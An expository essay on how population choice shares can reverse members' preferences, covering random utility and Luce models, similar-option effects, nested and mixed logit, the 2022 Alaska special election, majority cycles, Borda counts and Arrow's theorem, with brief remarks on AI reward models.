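# When a population's choice shares reverse the preferences of its members

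## Preferences, choice shares and what counts as a reversal

A choice share is the fraction of a population's choices that go to one option. Economists infer preferences from choice shares, firms use them to forecast demand, and developers of AI systems train models on the responses that people pick. All three rely on much the same inference, that if people choose A more often than B, they prefer A to B. This is often correct, but under some ordinary conditions A gets the larger share even though most people, or even all of them, prefer B.

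Suppose 100 people have preferences over three options. Forty rank A first, B second and C last. Thirty-five rank B first, then C, then A, and 25 rank C first, then B, then A. Each person always chooses the available option they rank highest. Offered only A and B, 60 people choose B, because both of the smaller groups rank it above A. Offered all three, 40 choose A, 35 choose B and 25 choose C. The menu, meaning the set of options a person can choose from on one occasion, differs between the two cases, but everyone's preferences are the same.

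The three-option shares correctly show that A is the most common first choice, but not that everyone else ranks it last. The two-option shares show that B is the pairwise majority, the option that more than half of people choose when only two are on offer.

Whether the three-option shares mislead depends on what someone wanted to learn from them. A reversal occurs when the data rank A above B but the preference the analyst wants to measure ranks B above A, so any claim of a reversal has to name that preference. The three-option shares reverse the pairwise majority and the individual rankings of 60 people, but not the order of the options by how many people like each one best.

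### Rankings, probabilities and shares

A ranking is one person's ordering of the options from best to worst. A choice probability is how often one person would choose a given option from a particular menu if they faced the same choice repeatedly. A choice share describes a whole population.

In the population of 100, every choice probability is 0 or 1, but real people are less consistent. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews several decades of experiments and reports that when people see the same two gambles twice, they change their minds on roughly a quarter of pairs if the gambles have about the same expected value but differ in risk. In one of the studies it covers, John Hey gave 53 people the same 100 choices between gambles in each of five sessions. On average, people changed 11% of their answers between the first session and the second,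 and nobody answered identically in both. Some of these changes may reflect indifference, because participants could not declare a tie.

If a person's choices from the same menu vary, a single choice cannot define a preference. The classical definition therefore uses frequency. A person prefers B to A if and only if they choose B more than half of the time from a menu containing only A and B, and they are indifferent if they choose B exactly half of the time. This definition covers one person and a menu of two, so applying it to a population's choice shares, or to shares from a longer menu, requires a further assumption.

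The first of those extensions is problematic because different sets of individual preferences can produce the same choice share. Suppose 60% of choices from the pair go to A. As Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, every person might be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people might always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. By the classical definition, everyone prefers A in the first case, but 40% of people prefer B in the second. Mixtures of the two cases could also produce the same share.

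One choice per person cannot distinguish these cases, however many people take part. A second choice from each person would help, but most datasets do not contain one. If everyone picks A with probability 0.6 and the two choices are independent, 48% of people will give different answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If tastes are fixed, nobody's answer will change.

### Random utility and the Luce model

The standard mathematics of choice shares covers both cases with the same formula, which is convenient and also the source of a good deal of confusion. In a random utility model each option x has a utility U(x) drawn from a probability distribution, and the chooser takes the option with the highest draw:

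P(x | M) = the probability that U(x) is at least as high as U(y) for every other y in the menu M.

One joint distribution has to serve for all menus. Without that restriction the model could fit anything.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 modeled a comparison as depending on which of two fluctuating impressions is stronger at the moment. Around 1960 H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak worked out conditions that choice probabilities must meet under the theory. In their version each random draw is a complete ranking of the options, and an option's choice probability is the total probability of the rankings that place it above every other option on the menu. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden made the theory a practical tool for economists, with uses such as predicting how people travel to work.

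Thurstone's fluctuations happen within one person, but the distribution can also describe a population whose members each have a fixed ranking. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, introduce the model this way, as the leading account of the aggregate choices of a heterogeneous population of preference maximisers. The population of 100 is a random utility model in this sense, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 on its three rankings. The same model would fit a single person who has the first ranking 40% of the time, the second 35% and the third 25%. Some models contain both kinds of variation. In the mixed logit, widely used in economics, the weight on an attribute such as price differs between people but is fixed for each person, while a separate error varies from one choice to the next.

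Variation in one person's choices can also be explained without random utility. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, 2015) cite experiments in which people seem to randomise on purpose, and model a chooser who weighs the value of the options against a penalty for choosing precisely. With the most familiar form of that penalty, the chooser behaves exactly as the next model predicts.

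This is the Luce model, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce; economists call it the multinomial logit. Every option has a positive weight w, and people choose options in proportion to their weights:

P(x | M) = w(x) / (sum of the weights of all options in M).

With two options, the Luce model becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A is w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). It is also a random utility model in which each option's utility is a fixed part plus an independent error drawn from the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

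*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) gives an example in which someone chooses from three options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The model reproduces these probabilities with weights of 8, 1 and 1. Without further data, the same weights determine the model's predictions for every pair. Offered the first and second options, the person would choose the first 8 times in 9. Offered the second and third, they would choose each half the time.

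That power comes from a condition Luce called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It requires the ratio of two options' choice probabilities to be the same in every menu that contains both. In the example, the ratio between the first and second options is 8 to 1, whatever else is on offer. (Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name is a different requirement, for voting rules.) When all the probabilities are positive and enough menus are available, IIA and the Luce model are equivalent.

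The 100 people violate it badly. An analyst who saw only their three-option shares and fitted Luce weights of 40, 35 and 25 would get the following.

| Menu | What the 100 people choose | What the Luce model predicts from the three-option shares |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A 40, B 35, C 25 | the same, by construction |
| A, B | A 40, B 60 | A 53, B 47 |
| A, C | A 40, C 60 | A 62, C 38 |
| B, C | B 75, C 25 | B 58, C 42 |

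The model predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. An analyst could not detect this from the three-option data, because three positive weights can fit any three positive shares exactly.

### When every menu gives the same order

IIA is a much stronger condition than we need to infer "preferred" from "chosen more". It would be enough for whichever option is ahead to stay ahead, even if the ratio of A to B changed.

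Regularity, one of the weaker conditions that theorists use, requires that adding an option to a menu never raises the choice probability of an option already there. Every random utility model satisfies it, because a draw that puts A above both B and C also puts A above B alone, so A cannot lose choices when C is removed. The 100 people satisfy it too. When C is added, A keeps the 40 choices it had against B, while B falls from 60 to 35. The order of A and B still reverses, because regularity only prevents existing options from gaining share and does not restrict how the losses are divided among them.

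Simple scalability comes closer to justifying the inference. Each option has a fixed number, its scale value, and choice probabilities depend only on these values. An option's probability rises with its own value and falls with its rivals' values. The Luce model is a special case. Because the values are fixed and the higher-valued of two options always has the higher probability, the two keep the same order on every menu that contains both.

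Scale values are not observable, but in 1972 Amos Tversky gave an equivalent condition on the choices themselves, called order independence. Suppose one menu contains both A and B, and a second contains neither. Under order independence, people choose A at least as often as B from the first menu if and only if adding A to the second menu leaves each option already there with no more choices than adding B would. Loosely, the option chosen more often also draws more choices away from other options. Si gives the formal statement and its equivalence to simple scalability across menus of all sizes. The condition excludes probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, because a person who always chooses their favourite gives zero probability to both the second-best option and the worst, and that tie doesn't show which of the two the person prefers.

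Tversky's condition implies a single order of the options across all menus. Given a third option C, the condition determines the order of A and B in every menu containing both by comparing how much share C loses to A in the menu {A, C} with how much it loses to B in the menu {B, C}. This comparison involves only those two menus, so the order of A and B must be the same in every menu that contains them.

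Simple scalability is sufficient for a stable order but somewhat stronger than necessary. Suppose a person picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 70%, and picks A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time when all three are available. The order is A, B, C on every menu. Yet simple scalability fails, because A has a higher scale value than B and so should beat C at least as often as B does, but A beats C only 70% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. A stable order requires only that if A leads B on one menu, it leads B on every other menu containing both, which Fudenberg and colleagues treat as a separate property.

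Papers use different names for these conditions. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, use "order independence" for the requirement alone. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) uses "simple scalability" for the condition that choice probabilities within a menu have the same order as utilities. Errors that are independent and identically distributed across the options are sufficient for that condition, but not necessary.

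Even the bare requirement can fail within one person. Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1960. A music lover chooses a Beethoven recording over a Debussy recording, say, 52% of the time. A shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the same Beethoven symphony. In Kohli and Jedidi's version of the example, the two Beethoven recordings split the 52% evenly and Debussy keeps its 48%, so the first Beethoven recording now trails Debussy by 26% to 48%.

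Differences between people can produce failures even when the individuals have no such oddity. Suppose the 100 people choose with some noise, each following the Luce model with weights of 400, 20 and 1 for their first, second and third choices, so that each takes their favourite from the full menu about 95% of the time. Each person satisfies IIA, and therefore simple scalability, and so has one order for all menus. Yet adding C to the menu reverses the order of A and B in their combined choices. From A and B alone, A gets 39.4% and B gets 60.6%. From all three, A gets 38.1%, B 36.3% and C 25.5%.

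For a Luce chooser, the probability of taking A from the full menu equals the probability of taking A from the pair, multiplied by the probability of not taking C. A population's share is the average of these products. Adding C to the menu therefore weights each person's probability of choosing A over B by their probability of not taking C, so people who like C count for little while the rest count almost as much as before. The 25 people who rank C first contribute about 24 choices to B when C is absent and about one when it is present. The 40 who rank A first contribute 38 choices to A either way. Simple scalability requires one set of scale values to govern all the choices, and generally no such set exists for an average over people with different scale values when the weights change with the menu.

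A menu of two is not safe from this either. Si takes an example from an experiment on snacks by John Clithero. In the pooled data, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. If one scale governed these choices, KitKat would stand further above fruit snacks than above M&M's, and the last figure could not be below 84%. It could be that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But fixed and perfectly consistent tastes would do it as well. Si shows that four groups suffice:

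- 58% rank KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks.
- 23% rank fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's.
- 16% rank fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's.

Their choices give all three percentages exactly. The mixture preserves the order of the snacks in this case, but the percentages can no longer be read as distances on a common scale.

If adding an option never raises any person's probability of choosing A, it cannot raise A's average probability either. Aggregation therefore preserves regularity, though not simple scalability. Si's two-person example is consistent with this, even though A's average share rises when a rival is added. Both people satisfy simple scalability. One chooses A over B 20% of the time and chooses A from the full menu 30% of the time; for the other, the figures are 70% and 80%. On average, B leads in the pair with 55%, while A leads in the full menu with 55%,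 up from 45% in the pair. Averaging produces this change of order, but it does not produce the violation of regularity, because each person's probability of choosing A already rises by ten points.

### What an analyst might want to know

A reversal is always relative to some preference, so we need to distinguish the preferences that choice shares could reverse. For the 100 people, each of these preferences either definitely exists or definitely doesn't.

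The goal may be to infer one person's ranking, as when a shop or an AI assistant has to serve a particular user. Population shares then give only the odds that this person prefers one option to another. If B beats A by 60 to 40, someone who knows nothing else about the user should guess that the user prefers B, and will be wrong four times in ten.

The pairwise majority ranking is a property of the group. It puts B first, since B beats C by 75 to 25 and A by 60 to 40, and it puts C above A. A therefore comes last in the majority ranking, even though it has the largest share when all three options are offered. An option's Borda score, which is also built from pairwise comparisons, is its average rate of winning against the others. Because this score uses the size of each victory, it can favour a different option from the majority.

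An option's mean utility is the average utility it gives people. This assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Mean utility also depends on more than people's rankings. If the 40 people who like A care about it enormously and the other 60 barely mind what they get, A has the highest mean utility. But B has the highest if each step up the ranking adds the same amount of utility for everyone.

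The whole distribution of rankings is the most ambitious target, and both the majority and the individual odds follow from it. With three options and fixed rankings, we can recover it by subtraction from the shares on all the menus. Adding A to the menu of B and C reduces B's choices from 75 to 35. The 40 people who left B must rank A first, B second and C third. Adding B to the menu of A and C reduces C's choices from 60 to 25, so 35 people rank B, C, A. Adding C to the menu of A and B reduces B's choices from 60 to 35, so 25 people rank C, B, A. With four or more options, this doesn't work in general, because different distributions of rankings can produce identical shares on every menu.

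The subtraction also assumes that each person has a ranking. Caliari and Petri use a dinner menu to show how wrong this assumption can be. In one crowd, half the diners rank chicken first, steak second and frogs' legs third, and the other half rank steak first, chicken second and frogs' legs third. Chicken and steak each get half the choices, whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu, and nobody chooses frogs' legs when chicken or steak is available. In a second crowd, half the diners choose chicken over steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are also available, and the other half do the opposite. The shares on every menu are the same as before, but nobody in the second crowd follows a ranking. If chicken and steak had instead split the choices 51 to 49 on both menus, at least 2% of the diners would have to rank chicken first, steak second and frogs' legs third, but the other 98% could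 still have no ranking.

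## How a third option splits support and flips the order

Assume for now that everyone has a fixed ranking and always takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. When only A and B are available, a fraction a of people choose A and a larger fraction b choose B. Then someone adds C. A fraction α of the population switches from A to C, and a fraction β switches from B to C. Nobody switches between A and B, since C has no effect on how anyone ranks them. A's share is now a − α and B's is b − β, so A overtakes B exactly when

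β − α > b − a.

To flip the order, C must take more people from B than from A, by a margin larger than B's original lead. In the 40/35/25 population, B leads A by 60 to 40 without C. Adding C takes 25 people from B and none from A, which is more than B's lead of 20.

The people who leave A for C rank C first, A second and B third, while those who leave B for C rank B second and A third. A flip therefore depends on the second choices of C's supporters, which the three-option shares don't show.

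C can't cause a flip if its share, α + β, is smaller than B's lead, no matter how many of its supporters come from B. If its share is only slightly larger than the lead, nearly all of its supporters must come from B for the order to flip. For example, if B leads by 20 points and C gets 25%, more than 22.5 of those 25 points must come from B. If C took 22 points from B and three from A, B would still be ahead, by 38% to 37%.

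Under the Luce model, which keeps the same order on every menu, C would take share from A and B in proportion to their existing shares. If C got 25%, it would take 15 points from B and 10 from A, leaving B ahead by 45 to 30. Real options often take share much less proportionally, because similar options appeal to the same people.

### Options that resemble each other

Debreu objected to Luce on this point with an example about Beethoven and Debussy recordings. Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019), in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, quote his original numbers, in which a listener picks a Debussy quartet over either of two equally good Beethoven recordings 3/5 of the time. These shares give Luce weights of 3 for Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven, so the model gives Debussy only 3/7 when all three recordings are on offer. The model therefore implies that the listener prefers Debussy if the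 shop stocks one Beethoven recording, but Beethoven if it stocks two.

We would naturally expect Debussy to keep its 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings to get 1/5 each. Kruis and colleagues report that comparable experiments have since supported this expectation. Debreu was describing one person, but a population would produce the same shares if 60% always wanted Debussy and 40% wanted Beethoven under either conductor.

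Transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus problem. In Bierlaire's teaching version, in *Nested logit models*, a car and a bus take equally long, so the Luce model gives each half the travellers. If some buses are red and the rest blue, and the model treats the colours as separate options, it gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus a third each. But if nobody cares about the colour, drivers have no reason to switch to a bus, so the shares should be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

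Two opposite mistakes are easy to confuse here. Someone who fits the Luce model to the choice between car and bus, and then adds a second bus colour, will predict that two thirds of travellers take a bus, which is too many. Someone who reads preferences straight from the true three-option shares will see twice as many people in cars as on red buses, and may conclude that people prefer cars. Fitting the Luce model to those three shares doesn't help, because the model then predicts that the car would beat a single bus by two to one.

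If a perfect duplicate takes half of the leading option's support and none of the rival's, the flip condition implies that the leader falls behind whenever it had less than two thirds of the choices in the original pair. In Debreu's example, Debussy leads Beethoven with 60%. Adding a second, equally good recording of the Debussy quartet would leave each recording with 30%, behind Beethoven at 40%. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for AI training, where two responses on a menu may be synonyms, such as "cat" and "feline".

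### Mixing groups that each satisfy IIA

IIA can fail for reasons other than similarity between options. The noisy version of the 100 people violated it as a group, although each person satisfied it. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, with two groups of equal size and two menus that differ only in their third option. The first row below is not part of the original example, but follows from IIA within each group. All figures are percentages.

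| Menu | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A 40, B 60 | A 90, B 10 | A 65, B 35 |
| A, B, C | A 40, B 60, C 0 | A 9, B 1, C 90 | A 24.5, B 30.5, C 45 |
| A, B, D | A 20, B 30, D 50 | A 90, B 10, D 0 | A 55, B 20, D 25 |

In Group 1 the ratio of A to B is always 2 to 3, and in Group 2 it is always 9 to 1. But across both groups, B is ahead when the third option is C, and A is far ahead when it is D. C attracts nearly everyone in Group 2, which leaves the choice between A and B mostly to Group 1. D attracts half of Group 1 and nobody from Group 2, so most of the people left choosing between A and B are in Group 2.

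The flip condition still works here, although these people choose with some noise, because it is only arithmetic on shares. A leads the pair by 30 points. C takes 40.5 points from A and 4.5 from B, a difference of 36, so the order flips. D takes 10 from A and 15 from B, which widens A's lead to 35. (The arithmetic even covers the attraction effect, in which a new option raises an old one's share, if we let α or β be negative.)

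C and D do not change how anyone in either group compares A with B, though an analyst who saw only the combined column might think they do.

### When the analyst draws the categories

The order can also change if an analyst relabels the options without changing the menu. Suppose 55 of 100 commuters take a bus and 45 drive. The bus ranks first in a table with rows for "bus" and "car". But if 30 of the bus riders take red buses and 25 take blue ones, the car ranks first in a table with a separate row for each bus colour.

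Combining similar options into one category can also mislead, because the category can finish ahead of an option that most people prefer to each of its members. With shares of 40 for A, 35 for B and 25 for C, a category containing B and C beats A by 60 to 40. In the original population that is a fair description, because all 60 of those people prefer both B and C to A. But suppose instead that the 35 people rank B first, A second and C third, and the 25 rank C first, A second and B third. The shares are the same and the category still gets 60%, yet A would beat B by 65 to 35 and C by 75 to 25.

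Economists often group several options into one. A car sales dataset may treat every version of the Toyota RAV4 as one product, and demand studies usually include an "outside option" that stands for everything not on the list. In *Random Utility with Aggregation*, Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2025) ask what analysts can learn from such data when they can't see what a category contains and its contents vary between people and markets. Their main example comes from a well-known study of 25 breakfast cereals, in which the outside option covers every other breakfast, from pancakes to omelettes.

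The usual approach treats each category as a single good with one place in everybody's ranking. Liao and colleagues prove that ordinary, consistent preferences over the underlying goods imply much less than this. The category data are compatible with some random utility model over the underlying goods if and only if they satisfy two requirements:

- Adding lumped categories to a menu of single products never raises the share of any of those products.
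- On menus without lumped categories, the choices fit an ordinary random utility model.

Regularity can therefore fail for a lumped category. The outside option may have a larger share in markets that stock an extra cereal. If the extra cereal is an expensive brand, the shop may be in a rich neighborhood, where the other breakfasts include smoked salmon. This can happen without anyone having odd preferences, because the "outside option" covers different food in different places.

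Either of two conditions restores the usual model. One is that preferences don't overlap, meaning that nobody ranks anything outside a category between two of its members. In the original 40/35/25 population, everyone ranks B and C next to each other, so the category of B and C meets this condition. The category beats A by 60 to 40 whether a shop stocks B, C or both. In the altered population, 60 people rank A between B and C, so the condition fails.

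The other condition is that the mix of goods behind each label doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. If every shop always stocks both B and C, then "B or C" behaves like a single good even in the altered population, and its 60% is a correct forecast for the two together. But it doesn't predict what happens when a shop drops one of them. Liao and colleagues think car brands may satisfy this condition, because each brand's range of models is fairly stable, but they doubt that outside options do.

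Liao and colleagues simulated consumers who follow a Luce model with utilities of 2 for x and 1 for y, so they choose x over y about 73% of the time. The outside option can contain a good with utility 3, a good with utility 0, or both. In the extreme case, x always faces the good with utility 3 and y always faces the good with utility 0, so x gets 27% of choices in its market and y gets 73% in its own. An analyst who fits only these two markets and treats the outside option as a single good with utility 0 will estimate utilities of −1 for x and +1 for y. Across all the mixtures Liao and colleagues tried, with a market selling both x and y also included, the estimate of x's utility minus y's ranged from below −2 to above 3, while the true difference was 1.

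### Alaska's 2022 special election

Choice data rarely include people's second choices, so researchers usually cannot see this kind of flip directly. Ranked ballots do include them. In August 2022, Alaska held a special election for its US House seat. The three main candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Voters could rank all three, and the Alaska Division of Elections published the rankings from every ballot.

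*Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) reports first-choice shares of 40.2% for Peltola, 31.3% for Palin and 28.5% for Begich. The ballots also show how many voters ranked each candidate above each rival.

| Pair | First choices | Head to head |
|---|---|---|
| Begich and Peltola | Begich 53,810, Peltola 75,799 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |
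| Begich and Palin | Begich 53,810, Palin 58,973 | Begich 101,217, Palin 63,618 |
| Peltola and Palin | Peltola 75,799, Palin 58,973 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |

Begich had the fewest first-choice votes but would have beaten either rival head to head. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) independently obtained the same counts in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) also finds from the ballots that Begich would have won both contests.

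The flip condition accounts for both reversals. Begich led Peltola by 8,408 votes head to head, but Palin took 34,049 first choices from Begich and 3,652 from Peltola, a difference of 30,397, which exceeded his lead. Begich led Palin by 37,599, but Peltola took 47,407 first choices from Begich and 4,645 from Palin, a difference of 42,762, which also exceeded his lead.

The head-to-head figures leave out voters who ranked neither candidate in a pair. The contest between Begich and Peltola therefore excludes the 21,272 people who ranked only Palin. Roughly 70% of them would have had to prefer Peltola to change the result. That seems unlikely, because 90% of the Palin voters who gave a second choice chose Begich. A campaign with only two candidates might have changed some minds, however.

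The party labels raise the lumping problem again. Together the two Republicans had 59.8% of first choices, but only Begich had a majority over Peltola. Palin lost to Peltola head to head, partly because 15,467 of Begich's supporters ranked Peltola second. Another 3,652 voters ranked Palin first, Peltola second and Begich last. Because all of these voters ranked Peltola between the two Republicans, the combined Republican share is an unreliable guide to how either Republican would do against her.

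Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one other American ranked-choice election in which the winner would have lost to another candidate head-to-head, the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. But they counted only final winners, chosen after election officials had eliminated the weakest candidates and transferred their votes. Their count leaves out elections in which the leader on first choices would have lost head-to-head but the transfers corrected the outcome. Most choice data have no transfers, so the count probably understates how often raw shares would mislead.

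### Nested logit and mixed logit

Economists have two standard ways to let some options compete more closely than others. One is nested logit, which Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) describe as the most widely applied generalization of the Luce model. The analyst sorts the options into groups called nests. In the model, a person picks a nest and then an option within it, following Luce's rule at each step.

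For the buses, the analyst puts the two colours in one nest and the car in another. If all three have equal weights, the probability of choosing the car is

1 / (1 + 2^λ),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how different the options within a nest are. At λ = 1 the buses compete with each other no more than with the car, and the formula gives Luce's answer of 1/3. As λ approaches 0 the buses become duplicates, and the car's probability rises towards 1/2. A λ of 0.5 gives the car about 41%.

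Nested logit assumes a particular grouping of options into nests. The lecture notes *Generalized Extreme Value Models* sort four ways of getting to work in Boston into a car nest (driving alone or carpooling) and a transit nest (bus or train). Random errors can be correlated within a nest but not between nests, and IIA still holds for two options in the same nest. With these nests, the model can reproduce a flip between car and bus but cannot reproduce one between bus and train.

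That restriction matters even in the 40/35/25 population. The obvious nest contains B and C, and it allows C to pull B below A. But nested logit then requires the ratio of B to C to be the same with or without A, and here it is 75 to 25 without A and 35 to 25 with A. The ratio changes because the 40 people who rank A first all prefer B to C, and they choose A when it is available. Nested logit can't describe this change because it doesn't account for which people switch to A.

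Mixed logit can produce this reversal because it averages the choice probabilities of Luce choosers with different weights. The two groups in the table above are a simple mixed logit, if we read their zeros as very small probabilities. McFadden and Train (2000) proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. *Mixed Logit* (Train, 2012) accordingly lists unrestricted substitution patterns among the model's advantages.

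The theorem guarantees that a suitable mixture exists but doesn't provide a way to find one, and McFadden and Train warn that the data may not be enough to determine the estimates. It also assumes that the analyst can add as many terms as needed to describe the options, but many applied studies use only a few recorded characteristics.

For example, an analyst might record only the prices of three laptops, one of them priced exactly halfway between the other two. In the model, buyers differ in how much they care about price, but each laptop also has a fixed bonus that is the same for everyone. A buyer can rank the middle laptop first only if its bonus is more than the average of the other two bonuses, and last only if its bonus is less than that average. Apart from random error, the model therefore can't include both buyers who rank it first and buyers who rank it last, however the weight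 on price varies across buyers. Adding the square of the price as a second characteristic solves the problem.

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026), an updated version of a paper by Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), gives the general rule. For a fixed set of options, a mixed logit can match every random utility model across menus only if the number of characteristics is at least the number of options minus one. In nearly all cases, that is also sufficient. The paper applies the rule to data on DVD sales with four products and two characteristics, one fewer than the rule requires. Half of the possible rankings can't be approximated well by a mixed logit using only those two characteristics. No mixture can produce substantial switching between products 1 and 3, or between products 2 and 4.

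The paper also gives an example of how this could cost a shop money when it has to drop product 1 or product 2. Product 3 earns the most per sale, and "product 4" means buying nothing. Half of the customers rank the products 3, 4, 1, 2. A quarter rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, and would switch to product 3 if the shop dropped product 1. The remaining quarter rank them 2, 4, 3, 1, and would buy nothing if it dropped product 2. The shop should therefore drop product 1. But the model can't predict much switching from 1 to 3, and it may predict that few customers would leave if the shop dropped product 2, so the shop may drop product 2 and lose a quarter of its customers.

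## Majority cycles and voting rules that disagree

Offering people only two options at a time prevents a third option from flipping the order of the first two. This works for the 40/35/25 population, where the majorities rank the options B, C, A, but pairwise majorities do not always produce a ranking.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered the problem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates it with three people, and three equal groups do just as well:

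- One third rank A, B, C.
- One third rank B, C, A.
- One third rank C, A, B.

The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so each preference has a two-thirds majority. Each person's ranking is transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But the majority preferences form a cycle, so any ranking of the three options contradicts at least one majority preference.

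Even when two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, two thirds can prefer C to A. An analyst who tests only the first two pairs could wrongly conclude that most people prefer A to C. If the analyst instead tests the options in sequence and drops the loser each time, the option that enters last always wins. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C go first, B wins and then loses to A.

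The three-option shares don't reveal the majority cycle, because each option gets a third, as it would if everyone chose at random. A Luce model fitted to those shares would predict an even split in every pair.

The groups don't have to be equal in size for this cycle to occur, as long as each contains less than half the population. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which 100 delegates rank four budget proposals. Twenty-five rank them A, B, C, D; 20 rank them B, A, C, D; 45 rank them C, A, D, B; and 10 rank them D, B, C, A. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45.

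### Three ways to count the same rankings

Plurality ranks options by how many people put them first, so it uses the same information as choice shares from the full menu. A Condorcet winner beats every other option head to head, and a Condorcet loser loses to every other option. The Borda count gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. An option's total is therefore the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters, and dividing that total by the number of comparisons gives its Borda score.

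The table applies all three to the 40/35/25 population and to a second population of 100, in which 60 people rank B, A, C and 40 rank A, C, B.

| | 40/35/25 population | 60/40 population |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | A 40, B 35, C 25 | B 60, A 40, C 0 |
| Head to head | B beats A and C; C beats A | B beats A and C; A beats C |
| Borda points | B 135, C 85, A 80 | A 140, B 120, C 40 |

In the first population, plurality ranks the Condorcet loser first, while Borda agrees with the majorities. Plurality can also reverse the entire majority ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters: one ranks the candidates A, B, C, seven rank them A, C, B, seven rank them B, C, A, and six rank them C, B, A. A gets 8 first choices, B gets 7 and C gets 6. Head to head, C beats B, and both beat A, all by 13 to 8.

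In the second population, the Borda count disagrees with the majority. Sixty people out of 100 rank B first, yet A gets more points. These points can be calculated from choices between two options. A wins 40% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, while B wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. An analyst who looks only at the A–B comparisons will get the majority right, but one who pools all the pairs and ranks options by how often they win will reverse it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to every pair equally often also ranks options by Borda score, which matters for AI reward models. Without C, B leads A by 60 points to 40.

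### What C's position does and doesn't reveal

The Borda count puts A ahead because of where people place C. The 40 people who prefer A to B rank C between them, so each of them gives A two more points than B. The 60 who prefer B rank C below both, so each of them gives B only one more point than A. These differences total 80 points in A's favor and 60 in B's.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same population, reduced to five people choosing between colours, and treats the result as a defect because C is an irrelevant option that should not affect whether the group prefers A or B. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) defends the Borda result in an almost identical population, split 55 to 45. Maskin argues that where people rank C is evidence of how much they care about the choice between A and B.

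His argument starts with an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the three options, so every way of assigning three utilities to them is equally likely. Call the utilities high, middle and low. If someone ranks C between A and B, the gap between A and B is high minus low. If C comes last, the gap is high minus middle, and if C comes first, it is middle minus low. So the gap is larger on average when C is in between.

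We can't tell from Maskin's result how much larger the gap is. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, they average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 from highest to lowest, so the gap is twice as large, as it is in Borda's points. For A to have the higher expected mean utility in the 60/40 population, the gap has to be more than one and a half times as large, because 40 people must outweigh 60. The ratio would be smaller than that if people typically loved one option and barely distinguished between the other two. The calculation also depends on the assumption that one person's utility is comparable with another's. Borda made such an assumption in 1784. In a translation published by the Mathematical Association of America, he gives each place the same value on every ballot because of "the supposed equality between all voters".

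The bigger difficulty is that analysts usually do know something about the options. Suppose C is a slightly worse version of A. Everyone will rank it just below A, which produces the 60/40 population exactly, and C's position then tells us nothing about how strongly anyone feels about B. More copies make things worse. If a fraction a of people prefer A to B, the rest prefer B, and the list contains k inferior copies of A, then B wins a fraction 1 − a of its comparisons and A wins

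(k + a) / (k + 1).

With nine copies, A wins 91% of its comparisons even if only 10% of people prefer it to B. B wins 90%.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better. The input to such a rule is a list of rankings, one for each person, with ties allowed. The output is a comparison of the options for the group as a whole. Arrow wanted the rule to meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in their modern form:

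- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible list of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking places x strictly above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows for every pair of options and every list.
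- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (Arrow's condition): if each person ranks x and y the same way in two lists, the group ranks x and y the same way in both.

Arrow's theorem is that with more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

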